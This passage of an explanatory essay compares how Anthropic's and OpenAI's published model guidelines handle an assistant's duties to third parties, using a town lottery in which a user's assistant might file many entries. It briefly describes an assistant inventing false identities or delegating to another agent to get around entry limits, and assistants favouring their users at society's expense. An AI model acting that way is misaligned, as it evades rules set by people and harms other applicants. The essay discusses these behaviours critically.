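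Priya's assistant could ask the other assistants about their users' needs, but they would have a reason to exaggerate, and Priya might not want her assistant to reveal anything about her in return. A coordinator has less of this problem, because it hears from everyone it serves. The town also knows better than any single assistant how many applicants and places there are, and it can limit each applicant to one entry without knowing anyone's motives.

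### What do developers tell their models?

*Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of the values and behavior it wants from its models, directs Claude's help mainly to its principals: Anthropic, the businesses that build on Claude, and users. Claude should also give weight to the interests of third parties. The January 2026 version gives the example of a negotiation, in which Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side but not represent its interests. Claude should also be courteous to AI agents that work for others, according to a passage quoted in *Claude's Constitution is an excellent guide for humans too*.

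This is close to the lawyer's role, with a stronger duty to be considerate. It would rule out inventing false identities to get around a limit on entries. It is less clear whether this role would rule out openly filing 50 entries where the rules permit them, since that deceives nobody and lowers each rival's chance of winning by less than one percentage point.

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, has changed its approach to people other than the user. The first draft, described in *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), included an aim of benefiting humanity, which meant considering harms to a broad range of people. *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes benefiting humanity as OpenAI's own goal, not one for its models to pursue autonomously. If models chose which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's view of what is good for society,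 the company would be judging moral questions on a very broad scale.

The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organizes the guidance around five values. The company's models should serve what people really intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, strengthen people's ability to choose for themselves, and act with care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that minimizing harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social norms.

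These values can conflict. Faithfulness to Priya's intent favours 50 entries, while care for the other applicants favours one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, says that the five values often conflict and that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they help little with hard cases.

Mowshowitz describes two changes by OpenAI that are relevant to the draw. OpenAI now says that a model should not get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action. If the town allows one entry per person, Priya's assistant should not have another agent file the other 49. OpenAI has also made controlling side effects a user-level principle, which a user can explicitly override. According to an AI model that Mowshowitz consulted, this would make little practical difference, since users could already do much the same.

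OpenAI also wants its models to point out consequences that a user may have overlooked and then let the user decide. Priya's assistant could tell her that somebody on the waiting list would use the place she is holding. Many people would probably give it up once they knew. This approach works less well in the draw, where giving up the extra entries could leave her with almost no chance of a place.

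Anthropic acknowledges that training is difficult and that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

Both documents mostly concern how one model should treat the people affected by its work. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a report by Iason Gabriel and colleagues, many of them at Google DeepMind, also considers what happens when very many people have assistants. It argues that an assistant can be misaligned by favouring its user too much at society's expense, and that assistants which each serve their own users can create collective action problems, where everyone acts sensibly for themselves but the group does worse than it could, as when all 100 residents file 50 entries.

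Developers could try to prevent this by agreeing on common limits for their assistants. But competition law often restricts agreements between rival companies about how they compete, and a company that stayed out could attract users by offering them an advantage. A limit set by the town would apply to every developer's assistant.
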